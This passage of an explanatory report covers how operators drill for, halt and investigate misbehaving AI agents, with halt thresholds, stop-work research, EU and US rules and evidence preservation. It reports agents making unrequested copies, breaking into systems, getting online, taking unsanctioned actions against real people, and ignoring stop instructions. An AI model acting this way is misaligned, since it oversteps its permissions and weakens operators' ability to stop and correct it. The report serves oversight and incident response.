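Confirmation matters because a message may go unread, and an hourly job may keep running after an engineer presses the stop button. Organizers should also count unnecessary halts in sessions where the odd activity is harmless. Otherwise, a team that shuts everything down at the first alert would get an excellent score.

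In an unannounced drill, the responders don't know that the fault is fake, but some people must know, including the owner of the affected system, the senior security person on duty and a controller with no other job during the drill. Organizers also have to warn any outsiders the responders might contact, or arrange to intercept the calls. Otherwise, an engineer could report a simulated break-in to a customer or the police.

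Anyone taking part should be able to stop the drill with an agreed phrase. The controller should stop it immediately if a real incident begins, the fault spreads outside the copy, or someone is about to shut down a service that customers need. Afterwards, the controller removes the fake accounts and jobs and tells everyone who saw an alert that it was part of a drill. Investigators could waste hours on a leftover fake administrator account in the next real investigation, or an agent could find and use it.

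### Do planted tests make people more alert?

Drills might also help by reminding people that anomalies happen. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers look for targets in simulated baggage X-rays. The volunteers' miss rate was about four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

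Many airports mix fake threats into screeners' ordinary work. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener catches it, the system reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fakes. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of 600 such images found that about a third had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners may partly be learning to spot fakes, so the 88% may overstate how well they would find a real weapon.

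*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites much worse miss rates for baggage screeners, as high as 95%. That figure comes from undercover tests at American checkpoints, which also depended on body scanners and hand searches, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a company should be wary of good scores in drills that staff can recognize as drills, for instance because the fake account always has an odd name.

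A more serious limit is that drills may improve detection of only the anomalies they simulate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a rare letter T among many Ls. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 test screens that always contained a T. The researchers then had students look for two rare letters, T and O, but for some students they planted only one of them. Those students got better at finding the planted letter but not the other.

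Eye tracking provided a possible explanation. After the researchers added planted tests, students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted more often, but they did not inspect more of the screen. Wolfe's group had seen a similar limit in baggage searches, where including a water bottle in 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

A year of drills about copied files might therefore make operators quicker to notice copied files without helping them notice an agent moving money. Searching for letters is much simpler than reading logs, so the effect may not be the same size for operators. But Landman's pilots also showed no detectable benefit on a fault unrelated to their practice. Mixing the faults may help, because students improved a little even on a letter that made up only a fifth of the planted tests.

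Another approach is to teach people what normal looks like. In four experiments, *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* trained novices to recognize 14 categories of permitted items, who could then search simulated baggage effectively for threats. Operators could study ordinary agent runs until a scheduled job nobody asked for stands out. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be harder than learning permitted baggage items because agents' normal behavior changes with each new model.

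Planted tests can also lead people to raise false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening, Chen and Howe added so many test images that the share of images containing a target rose from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms than under the usual system, in which two people check each image. Becker and colleagues saw hardly any false alarms with or without planted tests. The risk of false alarms probably depends on how closely harmless items resemble the target, and harmless agent activity can look very much like harmful activity.

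### What phishing drills achieved

The largest trials of unannounced drills concern phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into clicking a link or giving up a password. In a phishing drill, an organization sends its staff a simulated phishing email and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed a trial of these drills with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The health system randomly assigned employees to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups got different lessons after a click, either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about that specific email. The fifth group got only an error message.

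On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the group without lessons. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in such a large trial, but it is tiny compared with the differences between emails. About 2% of recipients clicked on a fake message about an Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked on at least one fake message.

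People had little chance to learn from the lessons, because only those who clicked saw one and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had not. They may have been more careful to begin with, although people who finished a fixed page showed no such advantage.

In two studies, phishing drills appeared to make people more likely to click again. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a study that offered half of its participants voluntary training after a click. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined 17 phishing drills with 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next, especially when the two used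 similar tricks. This was mostly because some people are more prone to clicking, but the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that explained how to report an email could largely remove the increase.

A phishing drill tests a quick choice by someone busy with other work, and the training is a web page that most people close. Operators would instead spend an hour on the problem with their own tools and then discuss it, which should help. The phishing trials are therefore weak evidence against operator drills, but they show that a sensible-sounding drill can achieve almost nothing. They also show why a company shouldn't trust improving scores, since an easier email could lower the click rate far more than the lessons did.

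### Why one company can hardly prove that its drills work

Suppose that half of all on-call teams respond correctly to an unfamiliar AI anomaly, and that drills would raise this to 80%. To detect that improvement, a company could randomly assign teams to drills or no drills, then give every team the same new test.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for comparing two proportions. The 0.65 is the average of the two success rates, and 0.35 is the matching failure rate:

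n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² ÷ (0.80 − 0.50)² ≈ 38.4

The company would need 39 teams in each group, or 78 altogether. If drills raised correct responses only from 50% to 60%, it would need nearly 400 teams in each group. UC San Diego Health could look for small effects because it had almost 4,000 people in each group, and each person produced a separate result. Five engineers who handle an incident together produce only one result.

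Very few companies have 78 on-call teams. With six teams in each group, even if all the drilled teams succeeded and only three of the others did, that would be weak evidence that drills help. A gap that large would appear about 18% of the time if drills made no difference.

Several companies could pool their results if they used the same scenarios and scoring. They could also compare response times, which are more informative than pass or fail results. A single company can at least avoid mistaking easier drills for better staff by preparing two scenarios, starting half its teams on each, and then swapping them. Finding broken procedures doesn't require statistics, since one drill is enough to show that a phone number in the emergency plan doesn't work.

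### When drills do harm

People who drill regularly may mistake a real alarm for another drill. On September 11, 2001, the US military's air defense staff were running a large exercise when air traffic controllers called about a hijacked plane. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The 9/11 Commission still concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response because extra staff were on duty.

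But those staff could settle the question in seconds by asking the caller. An engineer who gets an alert at two in the morning may have nobody to ask, and if the last three alerts were drills, she may go back to sleep. Staff need a rule to treat every alert as real, and they can follow it safely only if a controller is ready to stop them before their response to a drill causes damage.

Drills can also make staff resent their employer. In 2020, the internet company GoDaddy apologized after testing employees with a fake email promising a holiday bonus. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed phishing drills, but also studies that found stress and fatigue from too many warnings. UC San Diego Health promised that the results of its drills would not affect anyone's job. Under European rules, by contrast, airport screeners who catch too few fake threats have to retrain and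 pass a test before they return to work. That may be reasonable for a well-defined task, but operators who fear punishment have a reason to hide mistakes that trainers need to see.

Kieran Barry, an engineer at Google, recommends adjusting the stress of a simulated outage to the trainee. For a new engineer, that might mean an announced afternoon drill. Drills that wake someone at night should be rare, since they disrupt sleep and mostly test whether the pager works.

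Finally, a drill can mislead people about consequences. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who engaged with the lesson after a click were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, and suggest that harmless failures may embolden people. But people chose whether to engage, so the lesson may not have caused the difference. In a drill for operators, halting an agent usually doesn't interrupt any customer's service or destroy anyone's work. Organizers could make the choice more realistic by giving the fake agent an urgent job, so that the operator has to decide whether her suspicion justifies interrupting it.

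## When should an operator halt the system?

An operator who suspects an AI agent of doing harm can usually halt it without destroying it. There are at least four ways to halt an agent, and she can undo the mildest in seconds. How sure she needs to be before acting depends on which one she uses, what it interrupts and how much damage the agent could do while she waits.

### Four kinds of halt

An AI agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a record of the task so far, the model returns its next action, and the program carries out that action and adds the result to the record. An operator can pause this loop between steps, remove the agent's access to its tools, isolate the machine it runs on, or end the loop permanently.

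| Halt | What it stops | What it costs | What stays recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any further steps by this agent | Work waits and deadlines may slip | Nearly everything, including the agent's place in the task |
| Cut access | Whatever the revoked passwords or tools allowed | Other programs that share a password may break | The running agent and its work so far |
| Isolate | Traffic between the machine and everything else | Any service the machine provides to others | The machine as it stands, though the agent can still change things on it |
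| Terminate | The agent's process, permanently | Unfinished work and the time needed to start again | Only what someone had already saved |

These steps are roughly ordered by severity, but a more drastic step does not always stop more. If the hypothetical engineer pauses or terminates her agent, the hourly copying will continue, because the server's scheduler runs that job without the agent. Revoking the password that the job uses would prevent new copies, and isolating the second server would keep anyone from collecting the files already there. She may need to do both at once.

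A pause takes effect only between steps, so if the agent has just ordered a database to delete its records, the deletion will probably finish. Telling the agent to stop is even less reliable. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that some agents keep going after being told to stop, so the control has to work without the agent's cooperation. Termination wipes the agent's working memory, so staff should save the evidence first if they can do so safely.

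Some vendors now sell tools for choosing among such steps. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*, describes ServiceNow's case for a graduated response that accounts for the agent's permissions and the business process it supports. The company has a product to promote, but the idea is sound. Halting an agent does almost no harm if it is repairing tests overnight, but a great deal if it is paying suppliers on the last day of the month.

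### A break-even chance of harm

The engineer can calculate how sure they must be before halting the agent. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's behavior is harmful, *C* the loss from a needless halt, and *L* the loss that a justified halt prevents, minus the loss from the halt itself.

If she halts the agent and the behavior was harmless, she has wasted C. This happens with probability 1 − p, so the expected waste is (1 − p) × C. If she halts it and the behavior was harmful, she has saved L, so the expected saving is p × L. Halting is worthwhile when the saving is larger:

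p × L > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a needless halt would cost her company $20,000 in lost work, and a justified one would avoid a $2 million loss. The threshold is 20,000 ÷ 2,020,000, or about 1%. On these figures she should halt the agent even if she is 98% sure that the copy is a harmless backup.

Halting can be the better choice even when the agent is very probably not doing harm. The probability of harm that justifies halting would reach 50% only if a needless halt were as bad as the harm.

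The threshold depends on both costs, and L is usually harder to estimate. If L were $200,000, the threshold would rise to about 9%. Microsoft points out that inaccurate medical guidance is a different kind of risk from inaccurate trivia, even when the same model produces both. A company therefore can't assign one value of L to every use of a model.

The formula also breaks down if L has no credible upper limit, because the threshold falls toward zero and operators would have to halt an agent at every oddity. Somani and colleagues were concerned with failures of human oversight that could be catastrophic. A company that believes its agents could cause damage on that scale should decide beforehand what those agents may be connected to, instead of leaving the matter to whoever is on call.

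### What the engineer doesn't know

The engineer has to estimate p, the probability of harm, because no screen displays it. She may feel that it is 5%, but she has probably never seen enough similar cases to check that feeling against the results.

The operator can start from published figures, though they are a poor starting point. Anthropic's review implies odds of about 1 to 23,500 that a test run included a break-in, and her threshold of 1% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 100. An alarming sign multiplies the odds by how many times more common it is in harmful runs than in harmless ones. To reach her threshold, the sign would have to be about 235 times as common in harmful runs.

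An unauthorized administrator account might well be that telling, but a strange note to another agent might not be if agents leave such notes every day. Without counts of how often these signs appear in harmless runs, the calculation mainly shows which records a company should keep. Anthropic's runs were also security tests, and an agent doing ordinary repairs might be less likely to break into anything, or might have less protection around it.

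Fortunately, she doesn't have to choose between halting the work for good and letting it run. Suppose that a half-hour pause costs $1,000 and gives her time to find out whether the copy is harmful. With p at 0.5%, her options look like this:

- *Let it run.* The expected loss is 0.5% of $2 million, or $10,000.
- *Stop the work altogether.* There is a 99.5% chance of wasting $20,000, for an expected loss of $19,900.
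- *Pause and look.* The loss is $1,000.

Pausing is by far the cheapest option, even though p is below the 1% threshold. On these figures, it is the best choice whenever p is between 0.05% and 95%. Even if a half-hour check missed one harmful case in five, the expected loss would rise only to about $3,000.

The advantage disappears if the harm continues during the pause, as it would with the hourly copy, or if half an hour isn't enough. The cause of an AI system's behavior can stay unclear for weeks, but the operator usually needs to learn only what the job copied, where the files went and whether anyone had asked for them.

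### The price of needless halts

A team that halts an agent whenever p reaches 1% will look foolish most of the time, and colleagues will mostly remember the needless halts. About 99 of every 100 halts at exactly that level would be needless, at a total cost of $1.98 million. The one justified halt would save $2 million, so the policy breaks even.

People stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss and two colleagues had volunteers work on a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. Most responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine. If an operator's halts nearly always turn out to be unnecessary, managers may start asking her to wait, or take away her permission to halt anything.

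C should include this. It is also a reason to prefer short pauses, because colleagues will forgive a ten-minute delay more readily than a lost night's work. Someone should tell colleagues in advance that most halts will turn out to be unnecessary, so that the first few unnecessary ones don't look like bad judgment.

Stopping a system can also harm people outside the company that runs it. Colonial Pipeline carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Early on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of the firm's business computers. A control-room supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 a.m. staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline, as chief executive Joseph Blount later told the Senate. The pipeline stayed shut for five days. Drivers lined up for fuel, and many gas stations ran out.

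Investigators later found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. The supervisor could not have known that at dawn, so the halt was defensible, but millions of people bore the consequences. Halting an AI agent that assigns ambulances or adjusts a power grid would raise the same problem. The safe response may be to hand its work to a simpler program or to people before shutting down the agent.

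Preparing a manual fallback makes every halt less disruptive, whether or not the halt was needed. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, part of Amazon's guidance for companies that run agents on its cloud service, recommends written manual procedures for each critical process that depends on agents. It also warns against keeping emergency instructions on a system that relies on the agents, because nobody could open them if the agents failed. The same warning applies to the controls for halting an agent.

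### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, began using new software to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. According to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had not used since 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched it on. The old function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

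While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which it sold the shares.

Staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because those servers still held the old function, and incoming orders now triggered it there too.

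Knight's staff undid the latest change because they guessed that the new code was causing the failure. That is a sensible first move in many computer failures, and they had good reason to suspect the new code, but the guess was wrong. Cutting the system's connection to the exchanges would have worked whatever the cause was. Knight would have had to turn customers away for a while, but that would have done far less harm than losing $10 million a minute.

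The case also shows how L changes during an incident. Money already lost doesn't count, because no halt can recover it. After 20 minutes, a halt at Knight would still have been worth making to prevent losses over the next 25. The decision depends on how much damage the system will do while staff finish a repair, though staff who have spent a long time on it may feel that they are nearly done and should keep going.

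Knight's decision was easier than the engineer's in one respect, since a flood of unwanted trades was plainly harmful. But the SEC found that the firm had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff's response to a serious incident of this kind. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

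Knight had a limit that might have helped. The account that collected the unwanted shares was supposed to hold no more than $2 million in positions. By the end it held more than 3,000 times as much, because the firm had never connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

### Triggers set in advance

A *fixed trigger* is a condition that requires a particular response when met. AWS gives two examples for agents: an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, and a complete loss of the agents' infrastructure for 5 minutes. In either case, staff switch to manual work. AWS warns that without such triggers, operators lose time debating whether the situation is serious enough.

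Setting a halt trigger in advance gives people time to estimate C and L more carefully than they could during an incident, and to ask those who know the business. A trigger also protects the operator, because if the halt proves needless, she can say that she followed the rule.

But both of Amazon's examples detect agents that have stopped working, and the engineer's agent was working well. It had repaired the tests, its error rate was presumably close to zero, and all the infrastructure was available. OpenAI's agents were also succeeding at something when they took over the package server. To catch this kind of behavior, a company needs triggers based on what an agent does, such as creating an account, contacting an unfamiliar address or reading a password its task doesn't require. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and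 near misses, but leave each organization to choose them.

Airlines have long used explicit triggers. A typical policy lists the speed, position and rate of descent that a plane must have by a certain height, and requires the pilots to abandon the landing and go around if the plane doesn't meet these criteria. But the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) reported that pilots continued to land in about 97% of the approaches that failed them.

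Nearly all those landings ended safely, which probably taught pilots that the rule was too strict. Going around can also be dangerous, and the foundation noted that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome. If an AI company sets a trigger that staff consider too sensitive, they may well ignore it too. It would be better to start with a few triggers that staff accept and count how often people override them.

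Triggers can also discourage operators from using their own judgment. Many of the nuclear crews that Roth and colleagues studied waited for an explicit threshold when they could have acted sooner. Operators with a list of triggers might conclude that any behavior not on it is acceptable. A company can reduce this risk with a rule that staff must halt the agent if a trigger is met and may halt it at any other time if they are worried. Nobody seems to have tested whether operators of AI systems would halt an agent when no trigger had been met.

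### Is a person fast enough?

Many people in the field argue that halts have to be automatic because, as Microsoft has warned, AI systems can do harm faster than people can review it. Attackers' use of AI agents has added to the pressure for speed. CISA's December bulletin, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports numerous intrusions in which agents helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA also urged advance authorization. Although these attacks come from outside, an operator whose own agent misbehaves has just as little time to find a manager.

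An automatic halt appears to have worked during the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. As American share prices collapsed that afternoon, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. According to the official report on the crash, prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. We can't know what would have happened without the pause, but a person could not have decided on it in time.

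The usual reply is that an automatic rule can react in milliseconds, but only to events its author foresaw, and operators have no runbook for the events nobody foresaw. Verma (2026) makes a related point about detection in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. Companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after the incidents of summer 2026, but she argues that the ability to detect a loss of control, which containment depends on, has not kept pace.

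A company can partly answer this objection by listing what an agent is allowed to do instead of what it is forbidden to do. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such an *allowlist* for network connections where possible. If the engineer's agent had been allowed to reach only three named servers, the system would have blocked its copy to a fourth, even though nobody had thought of unrequested backups. The drawback is that a tight list will also block a lot of useful work, because companies use agents to work out for themselves how to do a task. Loosening the list will let more unwanted actions through.

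Automatic rules can also fail or backfire. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an automatic stop at OpenAI did not work on September 20, 2026, and staff ended the training run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and regulators withdrew it amid suspicion that investors who knew the rule had rushed to sell before trading stopped. An AI agent might also change its behavior in response to a rule it knows, and the October guidance tells organizations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

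The two sides of this argument are easier to reconcile if the automatic halt is only a pause. A mistaken pause does little harm, so software can pause the agent whenever it does anything unusual, even if the chance of a real problem is low. While the agent is paused, an operator can decide whether to resume it, cut its access or terminate it. This arrangement lets software respond quickly while leaving a person to judge situations the rule's author may have missed. It doesn't suit systems that people depend on from minute to minute, where even a short pause can hurt someone.

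### Why people with the right to stop work don't use it

An operator who has a button to halt the system may not press it. Oil, gas and construction companies often give every worker *stop-work authority*, the right to stop a job that seems unsafe, and researchers have studied why workers sometimes don't use it.

David Weber and colleagues (2018) studied what supports and hinders decisions to stop work. Their paper's title begins "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done," which describes much of the difficulty. A worker who stops a job still has to finish it, often with the same deadline and the same people waiting. A formal right to stop does little about that. It helps more if supervisors accept the delay and colleagues don't treat the person who caused it as a nuisance.

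In *Deciding to Stop Work or Deciding How Work Is Done?* (2021), Jop Havinga, Kym Bancroft and Andrew Rae questioned whether workers usually face a choice between stopping and continuing, and argued that people mostly adjust the job as they go. The engineer could easily do this by deleting the hourly job, making a note to ask about it in the morning and letting the agent carry on, without ever feeling that she had decided against a halt. A written prompt to choose between halting and continuing, and to give a reason, would at least make the decision visible.

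Uncertainty about who has the authority to halt a system causes further delay. In *Avoid “PR Spin” in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises* (Alger, 2026), John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, says the organization loses time because the decision to shut down network access often passes up the hierarchy until it reaches someone senior enough to make it. He wants response plans to name the person who may decide and give them "political cover" against critics who later say the shutdown was unnecessary. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits OpenAI's June 27 decision, for which nobody was clearly responsible.

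Colonial's staff, by contrast, did not have to search for someone with the authority to order a halt. A supervisor gave the order, and the whole pipeline was shut down little more than an hour after the employee found the note. Critics could still argue about whether stopping was right.

A company can also make its support visible. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent all the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony. One story proves little, but the ceremony showed every other sailor on board how the officers would treat someone who caused an expensive halt for a good reason. An AI company could likewise commend an operator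 who had a good reason to halt the system, even if the halt turned out to be unnecessary.

The research on stop-work authority comes from physical jobs, where a worker who continues may be risking her own life. An engineer watching an agent from home isn't in that danger, which might make her calmer but also removes one of the strongest reasons to stop.

### What American guidance and European law require

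The voluntary October 2026 guidance gives no figure for how sure an operator should be before halting a system, but it treats shutdown and restart as separate practices. Before an incident, NIST, NSA and CISA want organizations to have software that automatically enforces their response policy, and ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. After a halt, they want organizations to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.

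Johnson reports that the agencies also want "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. They want executives to be informed of the risks and then more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The advice on restarting is easy to defend, because an executive who had to approve OpenAI's restart on July 7 might have asked what else the agents had done on the server.

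Involving executives in pauses is more awkward, since it could create the chain of escalation that Strand describes. The advice makes most sense for decisions about whole projects, such as suspending all work with a model for a month. An operator who wants to stop one agent for half an hour should not need an executive's approval. Any worried person should be able to pause an agent, but after a serious incident, someone senior and well-informed should decide when to restart it.

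American politicians have proposed compulsory "kill switches." According to Stan, one bill in Congress would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while another would leave the switch with the companies. Experts doubt that a single switch would be enough to shut down an entire model, because large models run in many data centers designed to survive the loss of any one of them, and the developer may not control them all. An operator can usually stop a single agent, though, by stopping the program that runs its loop, wherever the model is running.

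The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The hypothetical agent that repairs software tests would probably fall outside this class.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state." This last condition matters for systems that people depend on, because simply shutting one off may not leave it in a safe state.

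Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes close to what the stop-work research recommends, since giving someone a stop button without the authority to use it would not meet the requirement. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act doesn't specify how strong the reason has to be, but "may" suggests that a deployer should not wait for proof.

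These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is August 2, 2028. Until then, employers will mostly decide whether an overseer has a working stop button and permission to use it.

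## What should be preserved and reported before the cause is known?

An operator who halts an agent without saving anything may never find out what it was doing. Some evidence disappears within seconds of the agent's process ending, while other evidence lasts for months. The operator therefore has to choose what to save and whom to tell long before anyone can explain the behavior.

### Save first what disappears first

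Investigators who recover evidence from computers collect it in an *order of volatility*. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) tells them to "proceed from the volatile to the less volatile." On an ordinary computer, they start with the processor's registers and cache, which change constantly. They then collect the main memory and the lists of running programs and network connections, followed by temporary files and then the disk. Logs kept on other machines, the layout of the network and archived backups can wait longer.

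Brezinski and Killalea also advised collecting evidence before analyzing it. They warned against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, because the contents of its memory will be lost and an intruder may have altered the shutdown routine to destroy evidence. They recommended that investigators bring their own tools, since an intruder may have tampered with the programs on the machine, and write down the time of every step.

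The order follows from how computers store information, so it hardly needs a trial. But nobody seems to have tested whether tired operators working with AI systems can follow it at two in the morning.

### What to save from an agent

A language model normally keeps no memory of its own between steps. Most of the information an agent has about its task is in its *context*, the text that the surrounding program sends to the model at each step. The context is usually small enough to copy in seconds, so it is much easier to save than a computer's whole memory. But programs often shorten a long context by replacing older parts with a summary, and the original text is then lost unless it was logged.

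The table lists the evidence an agent leaves, roughly in the order it disappears. The order will differ between companies, depending mainly on how long they keep their logs.

| Evidence | How it disappears | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Running memory and context | The process ends, or the program shortens the context | What the agent had read, and what it was about to do |
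| State of its environment | Software deletes a temporary machine, or files and permissions change | What the agent could reach, and what may have prompted it |
| Messages and files it wrote | An agent or a cleanup job overwrites them | Instructions to other agents, and the extent of the changes |
| Recorded reasoning | The program discards it, or the supplier never releases it in full | Clues to what the agent was trying to do |
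| Tool calls and network logs | New entries replace old ones after days or weeks | A record of what it did and where data went |
| Prompts and settings | Someone edits them while fixing the problem | Whether anyone told the agent to do it |
| Exact model version | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | A fair test of whether the behavior recurs |

Prompts matter for classification too, because investigators can't call something a control incident until they know that nobody directed it.

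Suppose the engineer finds the hourly copy at 2:10 and the next refresh is due at 3:00. The refresh will overwrite the files on the second server, so the copy is among the first things to save. She also needs the agent's context, the definition of the scheduled job and the second server's login records, which may show whether anyone has collected the files.

Much of this will exist only if someone arranged to record it. In slides for NIST's May workshop, Amazon Web Services (2026) reported that customers lack records such as model version histories and traces of agents' decisions, and added, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." Amazon sells services that collect such records, but the point is plainly right. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity similarly argued in an abstract for the same event (NIST, 2026) that investigations fail without a "reproducibility envelope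 captured before the incident," by which he presumably means the versions, settings and inputs needed to repeat a run.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends keeping at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls and queries an agent sends to its document search. How long to keep them is less clear. Logs cost money to store, and they contain customer data and passwords that an intruder could steal. But Anthropic found its April break-ins in July because it still had the test records, which a 30-day deletion policy would have erased.

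### Why running it again may not help

An agent may act differently when rerun because programs usually choose a model's next word partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to different actions. Setting the randomness to zero helps but doesn't guarantee identical output, since small rounding differences can still change which of two almost equally likely words the program picks. The environment may also have changed. A password may have expired, or another agent may have deleted the note that prompted the behavior.

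The AI Security Institute's incident gives some idea of how easily a rerun could miss the behavior. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute's finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, all in 10 of its 122 runs. If every run had the same 8.2% chance of such behavior, the chance of ten clean reruns in a row would be

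(1 − 0.082)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

An investigator could therefore run the test ten more times, see nothing and wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. It would take 36 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. That number depends heavily on the model, because the institute used several and one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions. If nobody recorded which model was running, an investigator might rerun the test with a different one and need far more than 36 attempts.

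Rerunning an agent can also repeat the harm. Rerunning it in an isolated copy of the system is safer, but an agent that misbehaved because it found an open internet connection may not misbehave in a copy without one.

### Saving and stopping

Advice from computer forensics can conflict with advice from incident response. Brezinski and Killalea wanted investigators to finish collecting evidence before shutting anything down, whereas Microsoft tells AI incident responders to contain the problem first. Terminating an agent may destroy the only record of what it was doing, but leaving it running may let it do more damage or delete its own traces.

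An operator can often stop the agent and preserve the evidence by isolating the machine and saving a copy of it. Many company servers are virtual machines, simulated by software on a larger computer. That software can suspend a virtual machine and save its memory and disk together. The operator would pause the agent, block the machine's network traffic, take the snapshot and store it where none of the agent's passwords work. The block should be set from outside the machine, because an agent with administrator rights could undo one set inside it. The operator can then terminate the agent and lose very little evidence.

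This works best if the company controls the machine, nobody depends on it from minute to minute, and the agent can do harm only through the network. It works less well if the agent runs on a supplier's service, because the engineer can't take a snapshot and has to ask the supplier to preserve its records. It also doesn't affect scheduled jobs or other agents elsewhere. Brezinski and Killalea warned that disconnecting a machine can trigger a hidden program that wipes the evidence once it loses contact. Pausing everything on the machine before disconnecting it reduces that risk.

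Stopping the harm has to come before saving evidence when people are in danger, when money or data is leaving, or when the agent is attacking someone else's systems. The added damage from saving evidence first is roughly the damage per minute multiplied by the minutes it takes. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so a two-minute snapshot would have cost about $20 million, more than any evidence was worth. The engineer's next copy isn't due until 3:00, so she can spend half an hour saving evidence with little added harm, unless someone is already reading the files on the second server.

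Even in an emergency, a colleague can copy the logs while the operator halts the agent. With good records, an early halt also loses less evidence. The AI Security Institute ended every run within an hour of its alert and could still catalogue 19 separate actions afterwards, probably because enough of the record was stored outside the runs. Records can also limit how much an organization has to stop. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organizations that can't grasp the scope of an incident may suspend far more than they need to.

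Repairs can destroy as much evidence as termination does. OpenAI's rebuild of its package server in July also wiped the agents' message board. Staff who tidy up an odd file, reset a password or restore an old version are usually trying to help, so they need to be told early to make a copy before fixing anything.

### The agent's own account

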